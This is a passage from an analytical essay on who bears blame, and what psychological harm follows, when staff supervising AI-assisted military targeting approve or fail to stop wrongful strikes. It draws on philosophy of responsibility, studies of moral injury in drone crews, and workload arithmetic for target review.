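The most radical reply accepts that there may be a responsibility gap but denies that a just war always needs someone to answer for each death. Suppose a staff working without AI mistakenly kills 100 civilians in a month, and someone is clearly to blame for 30 of the deaths. With AI, it would kill 60, and someone would be to blame for five. People living in the area, not knowing who would be hit, would surely prefer the staff to use AI. It would be strange to insist on 40 extra deaths so that someone is to blame for more of them.

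Leveringhaus offers another reason to doubt the premise. Some moral theories judge a killing mainly by whether the person killed was a legitimate target, for example because that person posed an unjust threat. On such a view, killing an enemy fighter can be permissible even if nobody is answerable for the death. This argument is less applicable to the clinic, because the patients were not legitimate targets on any view.

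Sparrow could answer that a gap in responsibility would soon cause harm. He argues that wars would be fought very differently if it became impossible to identify and prosecute those responsible. Commanders who know that nobody will answer for mistakes may cut the checks that kept deaths at 60, or approve so many more strikes that deaths pass 100. His point about respect also holds even if the AI saves lives overall, because the families of the 60 can reasonably want more than a favourable average. Leveringhaus notes that states can pay for harm that no individual deserves blame for, as the United States has done in Afghanistan, but a payment does not tell a family why someone died.

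For decision-support systems, Sparrow's three candidates leave out many people who could be at fault, such as those who set the pace, chose the software, left the database uncorrected or ignored a warning. Often at least one of them could have done better, so responsibility gaps are probably uncommon. A gap remains when everyone took reasonable care. The more frequent danger is that the wrong person gets blamed for someone else's fault.

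### Moral crumple zones

The crumple zone at the front of a car absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish borrowed the idea to describe how blame works after accidents with automated systems. A moral crumple zone is the person nearest the controls, who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisation that built or bought it.

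Devitt applies the idea to soldiers. Armies often attribute civilian deaths to "bad apples", who kill deliberately, or "mad apples", who have lost the ability to make sound decisions. She adds "cooked" apples, good people whom the military has put in situations where they cannot make good decisions. They may have had too little time, received the wrong information, or trusted a system that had rarely needed correcting. She draws on the political scientist Neta Crawford, who argues that armies blame civilian deaths on accidents or individual failings when the causes are their own rules, procedures and training. Some of these soldiers are unfairly blamed by others, and some blame themselves, which can contribute to moral injury.

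Her main example is civilian. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software kept changing how it classified her. Uber had turned down some safety settings because the alerts distracted its drivers, and had cut the staff in each car from two to one the year before. The driver had not been watching the road, and the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact.

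The driver's case never went to trial, although Devitt writes that a judge held her solely liable. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal accident investigators had blamed the driver's distraction by a phone and criticised Uber's weak safety procedures. The driver did do something wrong, but she alone bore the criminal consequences of a failure that her employer had made more likely. Decades of research had already shown that people's attention drifts when they monitor machines.

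Devitt also cites the Kunduz hospital strike, after which the military disciplined people involved in the attack but, she writes, nobody higher up took responsibility for the systems behind it. This example fits less well because the journalist she relies on lists a general among those punished. The gunship crew, who fired at the wrong building, also had more control than someone approving a mislabelled entry on a list.

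The Pentagon's unpublished report on the Minab strike could create a crumple zone. If it leads to punishment for a few analysts but does not address the commanders who reportedly bypassed warnings, or the order for an overwhelming first day, the analysts will take blame that belongs to others.

The idea can also be used to excuse too much. A supervisor who had an hour, a working video feed and permission to refuse was not "cooked", even if the system was badly designed in other ways. A fair test is to ask what a competent and conscientious colleague would have done under the same conditions. If most would have approved the strike too, the fault probably lies with whoever designed the system and set those conditions. If most would have opened the folder and seen the ambulances, the supervisor deserves blame despite the system's flaws.

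Devitt wants armies to look for these conditions before anyone is killed. She proposes interviewing people about the decisions they make with a new system, and asking when they felt responsible, free to use their own judgment, and capable of deciding. If analysts in an exercise report that they stopped feeling free once the ranked list appeared, the army learns that the list may be limiting their judgment. But the interviews would show only how responsible the analysts felt, and a well-designed screen could make them feel in charge while hiding a fact they need.

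### When stopping the strike is the job

Many people think it is worse to do harm than to allow it. On this view, a supervisor who lets a loitering munition hit a bus is less to blame than a commander who orders an attack on one.

In a 1975 article, the philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each stand to inherit money if a young cousin dies. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones comes in meaning to do the same, sees the boy slip and hit his head, and watches him drown. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. Defenders of the distinction between killing and letting die can answer that both men are exceptionally wicked and that the difference matters in ordinary cases. They say we have a strict duty not to kill strangers but only a limited duty to rescue them, because otherwise we would spend our whole lives rescuing people.

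The defence of having merely failed to act is much weaker for someone whose job is to prevent the harm. A lifeguard on duty can't claim, as another swimmer might, that rescuing a drowning child was somebody else's business, because parents have stopped watching on the strength of the lifeguard being there. In 1902, an English court convicted a railway gatekeeper of manslaughter after he went to lunch and left a level crossing open, and a train killed a man on a hay cart. The gatekeeper had done nothing to the man, but people crossed the line when the gate was open because they trusted him to shut it for trains.

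A supervisor on the loop is in the lifeguard's position. The commander launches the munition partly because someone will be watching, and might not launch it otherwise. Miller similarly considers a ship whose guns fire automatically at attacking aircraft after a short delay. Because the delay gives the operator a chance to intervene, Miller holds the operator morally responsible for failing to override the system when required, perhaps jointly with the analyst and the commander.

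A supervisor who sees the bus, has time to press abort and decides not to is therefore about as blameworthy as one who knowingly approves an attack on it. In most failures to stop a strike, though, the supervisor didn't see the bus, was looking at another screen, or realised a second too late. These supervisors deserve less blame than someone who knowingly orders an unlawful attack because they knew less and had less control, not because they did nothing. A supervisor in the loop who approves a strike without noticing the clinic deserves less blame for the same reason.

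The supervisor's duty is also limited to what the army has made it possible to do. If two munitions turn towards two buses and the supervisor has time to examine only one, saving one bus is all the job allows. The officer who assigned one person to watch both munitions is then more to blame.

### Moral luck

Suppose two supervisors skip the check on an image's date because they want to finish early. One approves a strike on a real missile store. The other approves a strike on a clinic, and 12 people die. Only the second will face an inquiry, even though they were equally careless and neither had any control over what the building was used for.

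Philosophers call this moral luck, a term from a 1976 exchange between Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel. Nagel pointed out that we blame a driver who neglected their brakes far more if a child happens to run into the road, even though we believe that people deserve blame only for what they control. He did not think this conflict could easily be resolved.

Whether skipping a check kills anyone can depend heavily on luck. Suppose that for one target in 200, checking the date would reveal a mistake that would otherwise lead to civilian deaths. If 200 supervisors each skip the check once, on average one of them will kill someone. Punishing only that supervisor teaches the others very little, since each has seen the shortcut work. It also treats the unlucky supervisor as a different kind of person from colleagues who did the same thing.

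It seems fairer to blame all 200 equally for their carelessness, while recognizing that the one whose strike killed people has more to answer for in other ways. That supervisor may owe the families an explanation and an apology. An army could act on this by reviewing a random sample of approvals, including those for strikes that went well. It would then find careless supervisors before one of their strikes went wrong, and if one did, it would have evidence of how common the shortcut was.

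Luck also affects which decisions people have to make. A supervisor on duty for the first day of the Iran war faced more than 1,000 candidate targets and a deadline, while one on duty in a quiet month might have had a morning for each target. The supervisor with more time may never find out whether they would have approved the school as a target on that first day. Devitt's "cooked" soldiers have this kind of bad luck, although their commanders often chose the conditions that put them in that position.

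Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would try to comfort the driver, but we would think less of him if he felt no worse about it than a bystander did. Williams called what the driver feels agent-regret. A supervisor misled by a false date might rightly feel it just as strongly without deserving any blame. Whether a supervisor feels guilty after a wrong strike is therefore poor evidence of whether they were at fault.

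### Who feels responsible, and whom do others blame?

The experiments on felt responsibility used settings fairly different from targeting. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people recruited online to oversee a simulated delivery drone. Participants watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

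In a study by Faas and colleagues, participants who had only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those who could choose between two, four or six. Feelings of responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with a choice. Participants with one action also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it, which matches the two usual conditions for blame. The researchers conclude that designers can remove bad options without reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as they leave a meaningful choice.

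Two features of the experiment complicate this conclusion. Participants with one action made better decisions in the first nine rounds because the AI always left them the correct action. They therefore caused fewer crashes, which may partly explain why they felt less responsible. Participants with six actions also felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, although nobody in any group could have prevented it by choosing a different action. An approval screen with several buttons might likewise make supervisors feel more responsible for a strike, even if none of the buttons could have made it lawful.

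The paper is inconsistent about whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports that their ratings of the AI did not change between conditions, but its results section reports a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. Ratings of the AI's developer did not differ significantly.

A supervisor who can only approve or reject a target still has a real choice if they have the time and authority to make it, because rejecting a target normally means that no strike takes place. The participants with a single action, by contrast, gained nothing by rejecting it, since the drone would still be in trouble, and people rejected all the actions in fewer than 2 percent of decisions. The cadets and officers in the Brussels experiment by Salatino and colleagues had a real choice about whether to attack, and having an AI adviser made them feel only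 slightly less responsible.

*In the loop, out of sync*, a paper for a 2026 conference in Utrecht, examined whom other people blame. Its two experiments, with 780 participants in all, used a story in which a hospital's AI system wrongly classes a patient as low priority and the patient dies. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the AI, the nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

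In the first experiment, 260 people read that the nurse was in, on or out of the loop. They rated the AI practically the same in all three versions. They rated the nurse almost the same in the loop as on it, but very differently out of it. Ratings of the IT staff and the board followed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The paper's written results give the size of these differences but not their direction. Presumably people blamed the nurse less when the nurse could no longer intervene.

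These participants blamed a nurse on the loop who failed to step in about as much as a nurse in the loop who approved the AI's decision, despite the earlier evidence that people judge harmful inaction more leniently. If the people who run military inquiries judge the same way, supervisors on the loop would probably not be treated more leniently for having done nothing.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. This made a significant difference to the ratings of the IT staff and the board but barely changed those of the nurse. The paper concludes that design failures shift blame up the chain, but the effects on the ratings of the IT staff and the board were small, at roughly 2 and 3 percent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained.

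This study is some of the best evidence that moral crumple zones exist in people's judgments. A nurse working with a system that nobody properly controls deserves less blame than a nurse working with a good system, but participants blamed them about equally. Participants also blamed the people at the top, but did not blame the nurse any less as a result. Hospital triage differs from targeting in many ways, though. For example, a nurse is supposed to save a patient the system has failed.

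*AI in the Sky*, by Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, used a military story modelled on the film *Eye in the Sky*. Commanders have approved a missile strike on terrorists preparing a suicide bombing, and then a child enters the blast zone. Depending on the version, participants learned that a pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launched the missile or cancelled the strike.

In the first study, 26 percent thought the human pilot was wrong to cancel, and 15 percent thought he was wrong to launch. For the machines, participants disapproved more of launching than of cancelling. Malle and colleagues suggest that people see a human pilot as part of the chain of command, so they judge him more favourably when he follows approved orders than when he goes against them. In a later study, participants blamed the pilot over 20 points more, on a 100-point scale, for cancelling than for launching.

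The result suggests that a supervisor who stops a strike commanders have already approved risks being blamed for a later terrorist bombing if the strike would have killed only terrorists. If the strike would have killed patients in a clinic, people may never find out, because it didn't happen. The result does not show that people generally dislike cancelled strikes, since more than 80 percent of participants in the later studies thought the strike in question should go ahead.

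The gap shrank to 8.5 points when the pilot had checked with the commanders and received full authority to decide. This reduction fell just short of statistical significance, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds, an army that wants its supervisors to stop wrong strikes should tell everyone beforehand, including the public, that the supervisors have full authority to decide.

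## What does approving or failing to stop a wrong strike do to people?

Supervisors may feel guilty about a wrong strike for years, whether or not they deserve blame. Psychologists have studied this kind of distress mainly in ground troops and, more recently, in the crews of armed drones, who see on video the people they kill. Those crews have mostly attacked targets that people picked, so their experience is an imperfect guide to AI-assisted targeting.

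### Moral injury, post-traumatic stress and burnout

Moral injury is lasting distress from committing, witnessing or failing to prevent acts that violate one's deep moral beliefs. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, coined the term because he thought post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not explain what had wrecked many of their lives. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, writes in *Conscientious Centaurs* that Shay used it to mean a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high.

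In 2009, Brett Litz and colleagues gave the best-known definition of moral injury. It covers "perpetrating, failing to prevent, bearing witness to, or learning about acts" that violate deep moral beliefs. According to *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, this definition moved the emphasis from soldiers' relationships to conflict within the individual.

One supervisor in a targeting cell may approve a strike on a clinic, and another may fail to stop a loitering munition and watch it hit a bus. An analyst who confirmed the clinic's label weeks earlier may learn of the deaths from the news. All three could suffer moral injury as Litz and colleagues define it. Shay's definition would also cover anger at a commander who demanded 80 approvals an hour and left no time to check them.

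PTSD starts with exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Fear usually drives it, and typical symptoms include flashbacks and a strong startle response. The main emotions in moral injury are guilt and shame, or anger if someone else committed the betrayal. A soldier who barely survives an ambush may develop PTSD without thinking that anyone on their own side did wrong. A supervisor who worked in an office on another continent, and was never in danger, may be too ashamed to tell their family what happened. The same person can have both conditions, but only PTSD is a psychiatric diagnosis.

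Burnout comes from long-term stress at work and consists mainly of exhaustion, cynicism and a sense of achieving little. A supervisor who has approved only lawful strikes can burn out from night shifts and staff shortages.

Researchers usually measure PTSD with a checklist on which people rate how much each symptom has bothered them in the past month. A high score suggests the disorder, but a clinician has to confirm it. On the standard questionnaire for burnout, the Maslach Burnout Inventory, people report how often they feel drained by their work, among other things. Moral injury has several competing scales. On one of the most common, the Moral Injury Events Scale, people rate nine statements, including that they are troubled by having failed to do something they should have done and that they feel betrayed by leaders they once trusted. Some statements concern what happened and others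 how the person feels about it, so a high score does not prove that the person has a lasting injury.

### "I could have stopped it"

Suppose a supervisor on the loop watches a loitering munition hit a bus that was recognisable for only two seconds. The thought "I could have stopped it" is true in the sense that the abort button was working. But people who feel guilty about failing to act can easily confuse what was physically possible with what they could reasonably have done.

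Hindsight makes this worse. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a 19th-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told how it ended rated that ending as more likely than those who weren't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Edward Kubany, a psychologist who treated combat veterans, found a similar error in their guilt. Many believed they had known beforehand what would happen, when they had only learned it afterwards.

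In a hypothetical case, a supervisor reviews 400 drone videos in a month, and 20 of them show an ambulance near the target. One of those 20 targets is a clinic, so when the supervisor sees an ambulance, there is a 5 percent chance that the target is a clinic. After the clinic is struck, the supervisor forgets the other 19 videos and remembers the ambulance as an obvious sign. A 5 percent chance may still have justified a phone call to check, so the supervisor's guilt isn't baseless. But the supervisor now remembers ignoring a clinic in plain sight, which is a worse fault than failing to make a routine check.

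Someone who regrets an omission can always think of another thing they might have done, such as asking for a new image or complaining about the staffing, while someone who regrets an action has only one decision to go over. The analyst who reportedly recorded changes at the Minab site in 2019 had more than six years to raise the matter again. Research on everyday regrets by Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec suggests that people regret actions more at first and omissions more in the long run. If the same is true of strikes, a survey taken soon afterwards would miss much of the guilt of people who failed to stop one.

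Whether guilt lasts also depends on how people explain what they did. *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on teaching ethics in field exercises, draws on Litz and colleagues to describe a harmful pattern in which soldiers blame a permanent flaw in their character rather than the situation they were in, and grow more convinced of this over time. A supervisor who thinks "I had 45 seconds and an old picture" has a better chance of recovering than one who thinks "I am the kind of person who kills patients".

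People who were trying to save lives also second-guess themselves. *Characterizing Moral Injury and Distress in US Military Surgeons* (Ryu, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 20 surgeons who had served near the front in Iraq and Afghanistan, and found that going back over their decisions was one source of distress.

Some guilt is justified, though. If a supervisor saw the ambulances, suspected a clinic and kept quiet to finish the list, a therapist would be wrong to tell them they could have done nothing. Treatments for moral injury therefore often aim at self-forgiveness and sometimes at making amends. Making amends is hard when the victims' families live in an enemy country and the strike is still secret.

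### How many drone crew members are affected?

The US Air Force has repeatedly surveyed its drone crews. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) assessed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3 percent reported symptoms that met the criteria for PTSD. The usual range for personnel returning from deployment is 10 to 18 percent. *By the Numbers* (Center for Deployment Psychology, 2014) noted that only about 1 percent of drone operators had the diagnosis in their medical records. A checklist can count people whom a clinician would not diagnose, but some operators may avoid doctors because a diagnosis could stop them from flying.

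A later Air Force survey covered 715 crew members who had watched at least one traumatic event in real time. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2019) reports that 6.15 percent of them met the symptom criteria. The odds were higher for people who were aged 31 to 40, who worked 51 or more hours a week, or who felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. The odds also rose with the number of events in which bystanders died.

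This last finding comes closest to the situation of a supervisor after a wrong strike. But self-blame and persistent guilt are among the symptoms of PTSD in the current diagnostic manual, so the survey may partly have measured the same thing twice. It also can't show whether feeling responsible made people ill or illness made them feel more responsible.

In *A Model of Moral Injury Antecedents in U.S. Air Force RPA Personnel*, presented in August 2026, Colon Rivera, Tett and colleagues measured moral injury itself among people who work with remotely piloted aircraft (RPA). About 370 people completed the Moral Injury Events Scale and reported how often they had seen 16 types of combat event on screen. Events that involved non-combatants or left people feeling responsible had the strongest links to moral injury, especially to distress over things they had witnessed. What people had seen mattered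 about twice as much as support from colleagues and leaders. Those with supportive leaders tended to feel less betrayed.

The researchers also found that support sometimes softened the effect of bad events, though in other cases the pattern was more complicated. They suggest that the people with the worst experiences may already have left the service, in which case the survey would underestimate the harm. The scale is also a problem, because someone who has seen civilians die is likely to agree that they saw something morally wrong, whether or not it still troubles them.

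Burnout appears more common than PTSD in these crews. In earlier Air Force surveys, about 20 percent reported emotional exhaustion and between 11 and 14 percent scored high on cynicism.

### Why the studies conflict

In their research review *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), who work at Chinese military hospitals, write that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among certain combat troops. Yet the main figure they cite is lower: 8.2 percent of US Army drone operators developed PTSD within 24 months, compared with 10 to 18 percent of deployed combat troops. The Army figure comes from *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022), which used medical and administrative records. It covers new cases over two years, so it is not directly comparable with the Air Force's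 4.3 percent, the share of people with symptoms when surveyed.

Much of the disagreement depends on whom researchers compare the crews with. Enemark's *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* cites a study of US military records from 2003 to 2011 in which drone operators had psychological problems at about the same rate as pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Tine Molendijk, a Dutch professor who studies moral injury, says in Radboud University's *Even with AI-controlled weapons and unmanned drones, warfare remains human work* that long-range drone operators report PTSD symptoms less often than troops who fought on the ground, but at least as often as fighter pilots. She says "we don't know yet" whether drone operators are more likely to suffer moral injury.

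Xue and colleagues suggest that PTSD rates may look low because operators were never in danger and so often do not qualify for a diagnosis. This is less convincing under the current diagnostic manual, which also counts repeated exposure to gruesome details through a screen if it is part of someone's job. Their review is also careless in places. One table lists social isolation as a protective factor for drone operators, although the text treats it as a cause of distress.

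Its most useful finding for targeting staff may be that crews who carry out strikes report more guilt and shame than crews who only watch, although their rates of diagnosed PTSD may be no higher. This would make sense if moral injury depends on what people have done and PTSD on what they have been exposed to. But intelligence staff are exposed to combat too, even though they don't fire weapons. In research cited by Xue and colleagues, 12.9 percent of intelligence coordinators reported high exposure to combat and 39 percent moderate exposure, all of it through screens.

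Shift work makes all these results harder to interpret. Xue and colleagues report that rotating shifts, weeks of more than 50 hours and more than two years in the job were more strongly associated with distress than exposure to combat was. Suppose crews work 60 hours a week during an offensive and 40 hours in quiet months, and nearly all strikes happen during offensives. Strikes and long hours would then both be associated with distress, even if only the strikes or only the lack of sleep caused it.

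To separate the effects of long hours from the effects of strikes, researchers need enough people who worked long hours without strikes, or who saw many strikes while working short hours. Even then, guilt can keep people awake, so some of the exhaustion may result from the strikes. The 2019 survey linked symptoms to both long hours and the deaths of bystanders, which suggests that neither explains everything. A general measure of distress probably picks up tiredness, but researchers may learn of shame over a particular death only if they ask about it.

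### Innocent and guilty suspects at a checkpoint

Surveys of crews cannot easily isolate the effect of killing an innocent person, because people who have killed civilians have often killed combatants too. The Israeli study *To shoot or not to shoot* (2022) tried to isolate it with three experiments, two of them set at a military checkpoint in the West Bank.

Participants imagined that they were soldiers guarding the checkpoint. They had been warned that men, women or children might attack with explosives, and their orders were to fire a warning shot and then shoot anyone who refused to stop. In the story, a man or a child approached with a suspicious bag and kept walking despite the warnings, and the soldier shot him dead. The soldier learned only afterwards whether the bag held a bomb. Participants then rated their guilt, shame and anger and completed the Moral Injury Events Scale.

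The first experiment included 120 Jewish Israeli men with combat experience. Those who had killed an innocent suspect reported more guilt than those whose suspect had a bomb. The second experiment included 495 men, about a quarter of whom had never served. This time the groups differed in shame, which was highest among men who had killed an innocent adult. Neither experiment found an effect on anger.

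The soldier had the same information when he fired whether or not there was a bomb, so the extra guilt or shame must have come from what he learned afterwards. His situation is much like that of a supervisor who reasonably approves a strike on what appears to be a missile store and later learns that it was a clinic. This suggests that following the rules does not fully protect people from feeling guilty about the result.

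The evidence is modest, however. Each experiment had 12 chances of a positive result, because it used four scales and tested each for an effect of the suspect's age, his innocence and the combination of the two. If the story made no difference and the tests were independent, at least one would still come out positive about 46 percent of the time. Both main results only narrowly passed the usual test of significance, and they concerned different emotions. The participants also only read a story, for which they were paid $1.20, and it barely affected their scores on the moral injury scale.

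The article's discussion section says that shame increases when the victim is a minor, but the results do not show this. They also differ from what clinicians have seen in Vietnam veterans, who had more severe problems if they were directly involved in events that killed or injured women, children or elderly people. A written story may be too weak to reproduce the effect of a child's death.

In the second experiment, right-wing and religious men reported less guilt and shame. The researchers suggest this was because the shooting violated their moral beliefs less. If so, a supervisor who feels nothing after a wrong strike may have had no objection to it, and an army can't treat low distress among its staff as a sign that they are choosing targets well.

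In the third experiment, which used a civilian setting, 206 men imagined a police officer fining a shopkeeper, or his young child, for opening the shop during a COVID-19 lockdown. Neither the age of the person fined nor participants' politics made a difference. The researchers take this as preliminary evidence that ideology affects guilt mainly in conflicts between groups. But a fine is much less serious than a killing, so the comparison can't establish this.

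### Does a machine shield people from guilt?

Alexander wrote in 2025 that the only data on new military technology and moral distress came from drone crews. Most claims about the people who supervise AI-assisted targeting are therefore inferences, though some of these people have spoken to journalists.

According to Alexander, Paul Scharre has written that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing, although he also worries about what people would become if they handed that task to machines. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Jai Galliott and Fady Alnajjar go further and argue that protecting soldiers in this way makes using such weapons an ethical duty.

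The strongest argument that automation reduces harm to targeting staff is that it requires fewer people. Suppose 4 percent of a 2,000-person staff, or 80 people, suffer lasting distress. If AI lets 20 people do the same work, at most 20 can suffer. Automation could therefore reduce the total harm while making the job much worse for those who remain, since each would have a hundred times as many decisions to live with.

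An Israeli intelligence officer who used Lavender gave some direct support for the shielding view. He told Yuval Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." But he is one anonymous source who spoke within months of the events, and people can be troubled later by decisions they found easy to make.

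### Moral enmeshment

Alexander argues that people may instead become morally enmeshed with their machines and feel that what the machine did was their own act. He draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought that when a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, the chimpanzee and the stick reach it together. A person and an autonomous weapon might similarly form a single agent. Alexander admits that this argument is open to challenge, and we can learn little from it about feelings, because a person might accept Latour's description and still not be troubled by a wrong strike.

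He also cites bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots, held funeral-like rituals for them and occasionally risked their lives to save one. This attachment is real, but grief over losing a robot is different from guilt over what a robot did. People can be attached to a robot and still blame it for causing harm, just as they can love a dog and still blame it for biting someone.

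His comparison with military command is more persuasive. Marines on patrol make their own decisions, yet their company commander may feel responsible if one of them commits a crime. Someone who launches a loitering munition also sends out something they won't control, and may feel responsible if it hits a bus.

Alexander's conclusion needs much less theory for a decision-support system, because the supervisor personally approves the strike and there is no need to explain how a machine's act becomes theirs. The Brussels experiment and the one by Faas and colleagues suggest that the software's recommendation makes the approval feel only slightly less like the supervisor's own, if the supervisor has a real choice.

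### Powerlessness

A supervisor who feels less responsible is not necessarily better off. Galliott, whom Alexander also quotes, has suggested that autonomous systems could cause moral injury if they limit operators' ability to make sure a strike is just. Nurses have a related problem, known since the 1980s as moral distress, when they know the right thing to do but their institution makes it almost impossible. *Compromised Conscience* (Lentz, Smith-MacDonald and colleagues, 2021), a review of 32 studies of police officers, firefighters and paramedics, describes moral distress as perhaps a milder form of moral injury and lists the inability to prevent death or harm among the common causes of moral injury.

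Soldiers describe something similar. Brouwers interviewed 25 current and former Dutch service members about morally stressful deployments for *The person underneath the uniform*, and they often spoke of powerlessness, anger and disappointment. None of this research concerns AI, but a supervisor who believes half the list needs another look but has 45 seconds per target is in much the same position as the nurse.

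*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applies work by Molendijk and colleagues to people who supervise drone swarms in disaster response. A constant flow of data can make these supervisors feel in control, then suddenly helpless when a sensor fails. They may feel remorse even if they broke no rule. If they come to doubt the criteria built into the system, they may stop trusting the organisation that told them to rely on it.

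These risks suggest that AI could change the kind of moral injury people suffer as well as the amount. A supervisor who had an hour and a working video feed will probably feel guilt and shame about approving a strike on a clinic. One who had to accept a ranked list may feel less guilt but more anger at the commanders who imposed it. The first response would resemble moral injury as Litz and colleagues describe it, and the second would resemble the betrayal Shay describes. The Moral Injury Events Scale has separate questions about betrayal, so researchers could test for this difference by comparing targeting staff who had different amounts of time and freedom to refuse.

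Responsibility in a targeting cell is also spread across many people. In *Moral injury in modern warfare*, the Israeli psychiatrist Braun (2026) argues from clinical experience that when responsibility is fragmented, people experience their own part in an event differently and find it harder to recover. An analyst who confirmed one label among thousands may not know whether they contributed to a death. That uncertainty might spare some analysts and leave others wondering for years, especially if the military keeps its investigation secret.

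### Numbness

Enemark notes that drone crew members' accounts do not match the claim that "cubicle warriors" might be too relaxed and unaffected by killing. Early critics of drones expected crews to treat killing like a video game, but Brandon Bryant, who operated drone sensors for the US Air Force from 2007 to 2011, told an interviewer who asked about PTSD that "my deal is more moral injury".

Joseph Campo, an Air Force officer, interviewed drone pilots about their strikes, and about 74 percent reported an emotional reaction (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Not Playing Around*). He also found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought the situation did not call for it or too many others would be harmed (C4ISRNET, *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds*, 2015). The pilots had reason to appear conscientious to a fellow officer, but numb people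 would probably not have held fire.

Drone crews seem to be affected by how much they see. The Intercept (2021) describes interviews by Wayne Phelps, who wrote a book on remote killing. One analyst had watched a man "being a normal dad every day for six months" and found it hard when the time came to kill him. A sensor operator said his worst day was when he killed a man and then watched the man's son pick up the pieces of his body. Unlike a soldier in a firefight, neither could tell himself that he had to kill to survive.

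AI-assisted targeting could take much of this away. A supervisor who approves 80 targets an hour never learns that a man is a good father, and may see only a name, a score and a yellow box. If watching people is what hurts drone crews, this supervisor should suffer less at the time. But the same knowledge may be partly why Campo's pilots held their fire. An approval screen that reduces supervisors' distress could therefore also remove one of their reasons to refuse.

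The relief may also be temporary. Litz and colleagues included learning about an act in their definition of moral injury, and a supervisor can learn that a strike was wrong long after approving it. Staff who saw the Minab school only as a Revolutionary Guard facility on a long list can now read the children's names in Airwars's record of the dead.

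## How should a supervisor's workload and health affect accountability?

Approving a wrong strike can damage a supervisor's health, and poor health can contribute to wrong strikes. A supervisor who has barely slept for a fortnight may look straight at an ambulance and fail to recognize it. Whether they deserve blame depends partly on who set their hours.

Workload and health affect accountability in four ways. Exhaustion and overload can leave people without the attention and judgment that fair blame requires. Fear of blame discourages people from reporting mistakes. Taking the blame for someone else's failure can make a person ill. An employer who creates dangerous working conditions becomes partly responsible for the results. This last claim rests mainly on moral and legal argument. Researchers have evidence for the other three, but almost none of it comes from targeting staff.

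### Attention, sleep and blame

Devitt traces the research on drifting attention to British naval radar operators, who missed more signals the longer their watch went on. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with volunteers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. A supervisor on the loop has a similar job and may watch a loitering munition for hours before anything goes wrong.

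People are poor judges of how much a lack of sleep affects them. In an experiment that Hans Van Dongen and colleagues published in 2003, some participants spent four or six hours in bed each night for two weeks. By the end, they did as badly on tests of attention and memory as people who had gone one or two nights without sleep, yet they reported feeling only slightly sleepy. A supervisor who doesn't know they are impaired has little reason to ask for relief.

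Drone crews typically work 12-hour shifts for weeks or months, according to Xue and colleagues, who link this routine to chronic stress and lack of sleep. No published study appears to have measured fatigue among people who supervise AI-assisted targeting, so we can only infer that they have the same problem.

Tiredness does not automatically excuse a mistake. A driver who sets off after a sleepless night is to blame for the crash that follows, because they chose to drive. A supervisor who stayed up playing games before a shift is in much the same position, but one whose commander ordered a sixth consecutive night shift is not. Under American rules, airline pilots must arrive rested and declare before each flight that they are fit, and the airline may not let a pilot fly who reports being too tired. A similar rule for targeting staff would work only if supervisors could admit to being tired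 without harming their careers and the commander had someone to replace them.

A supervisor with depression may have trouble concentrating on some days, but many people with depression can make difficult decisions and be held accountable for them. If an army treated every diagnosis as grounds for doubting someone's judgment, its staff would have a reason to hide their symptoms.

### How many minutes per target?

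Even rested supervisors can have too little time. If a team must review 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it must finish one every 86 seconds on average. With ten reviewers on duty around the clock, each has 14.4 minutes per target. If two people must check every target separately, each has 7.2 minutes.

More generally, the time for each check is 1,440 × R × w / (N × k) minutes, where R is the number of reviewers on duty, w is the share of the shift they spend reviewing, N is the number of targets per day and k is the number of checks per target. Suppose reviewers work 12-hour shifts, with an hour for meals and handover and a ten-minute break in each of the other 11 hours. They spend 550 of their 720 minutes reviewing, so w is about 0.76.

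| Reviewers on duty | People needed each day | One check, no breaks | Two checks, no breaks | One check, with breaks | Two checks, with breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 7.2 min | 3.6 min | 5.5 min | 2.8 min |
| 10 | 20 | 14.4 min | 7.2 min | 11 min | 5.5 min |
| 20 | 40 | 28.8 min | 14.4 min | 22 min | 11 min |

To give every target two separate 15-minute checks, the staff would need 55 people each working one shift.

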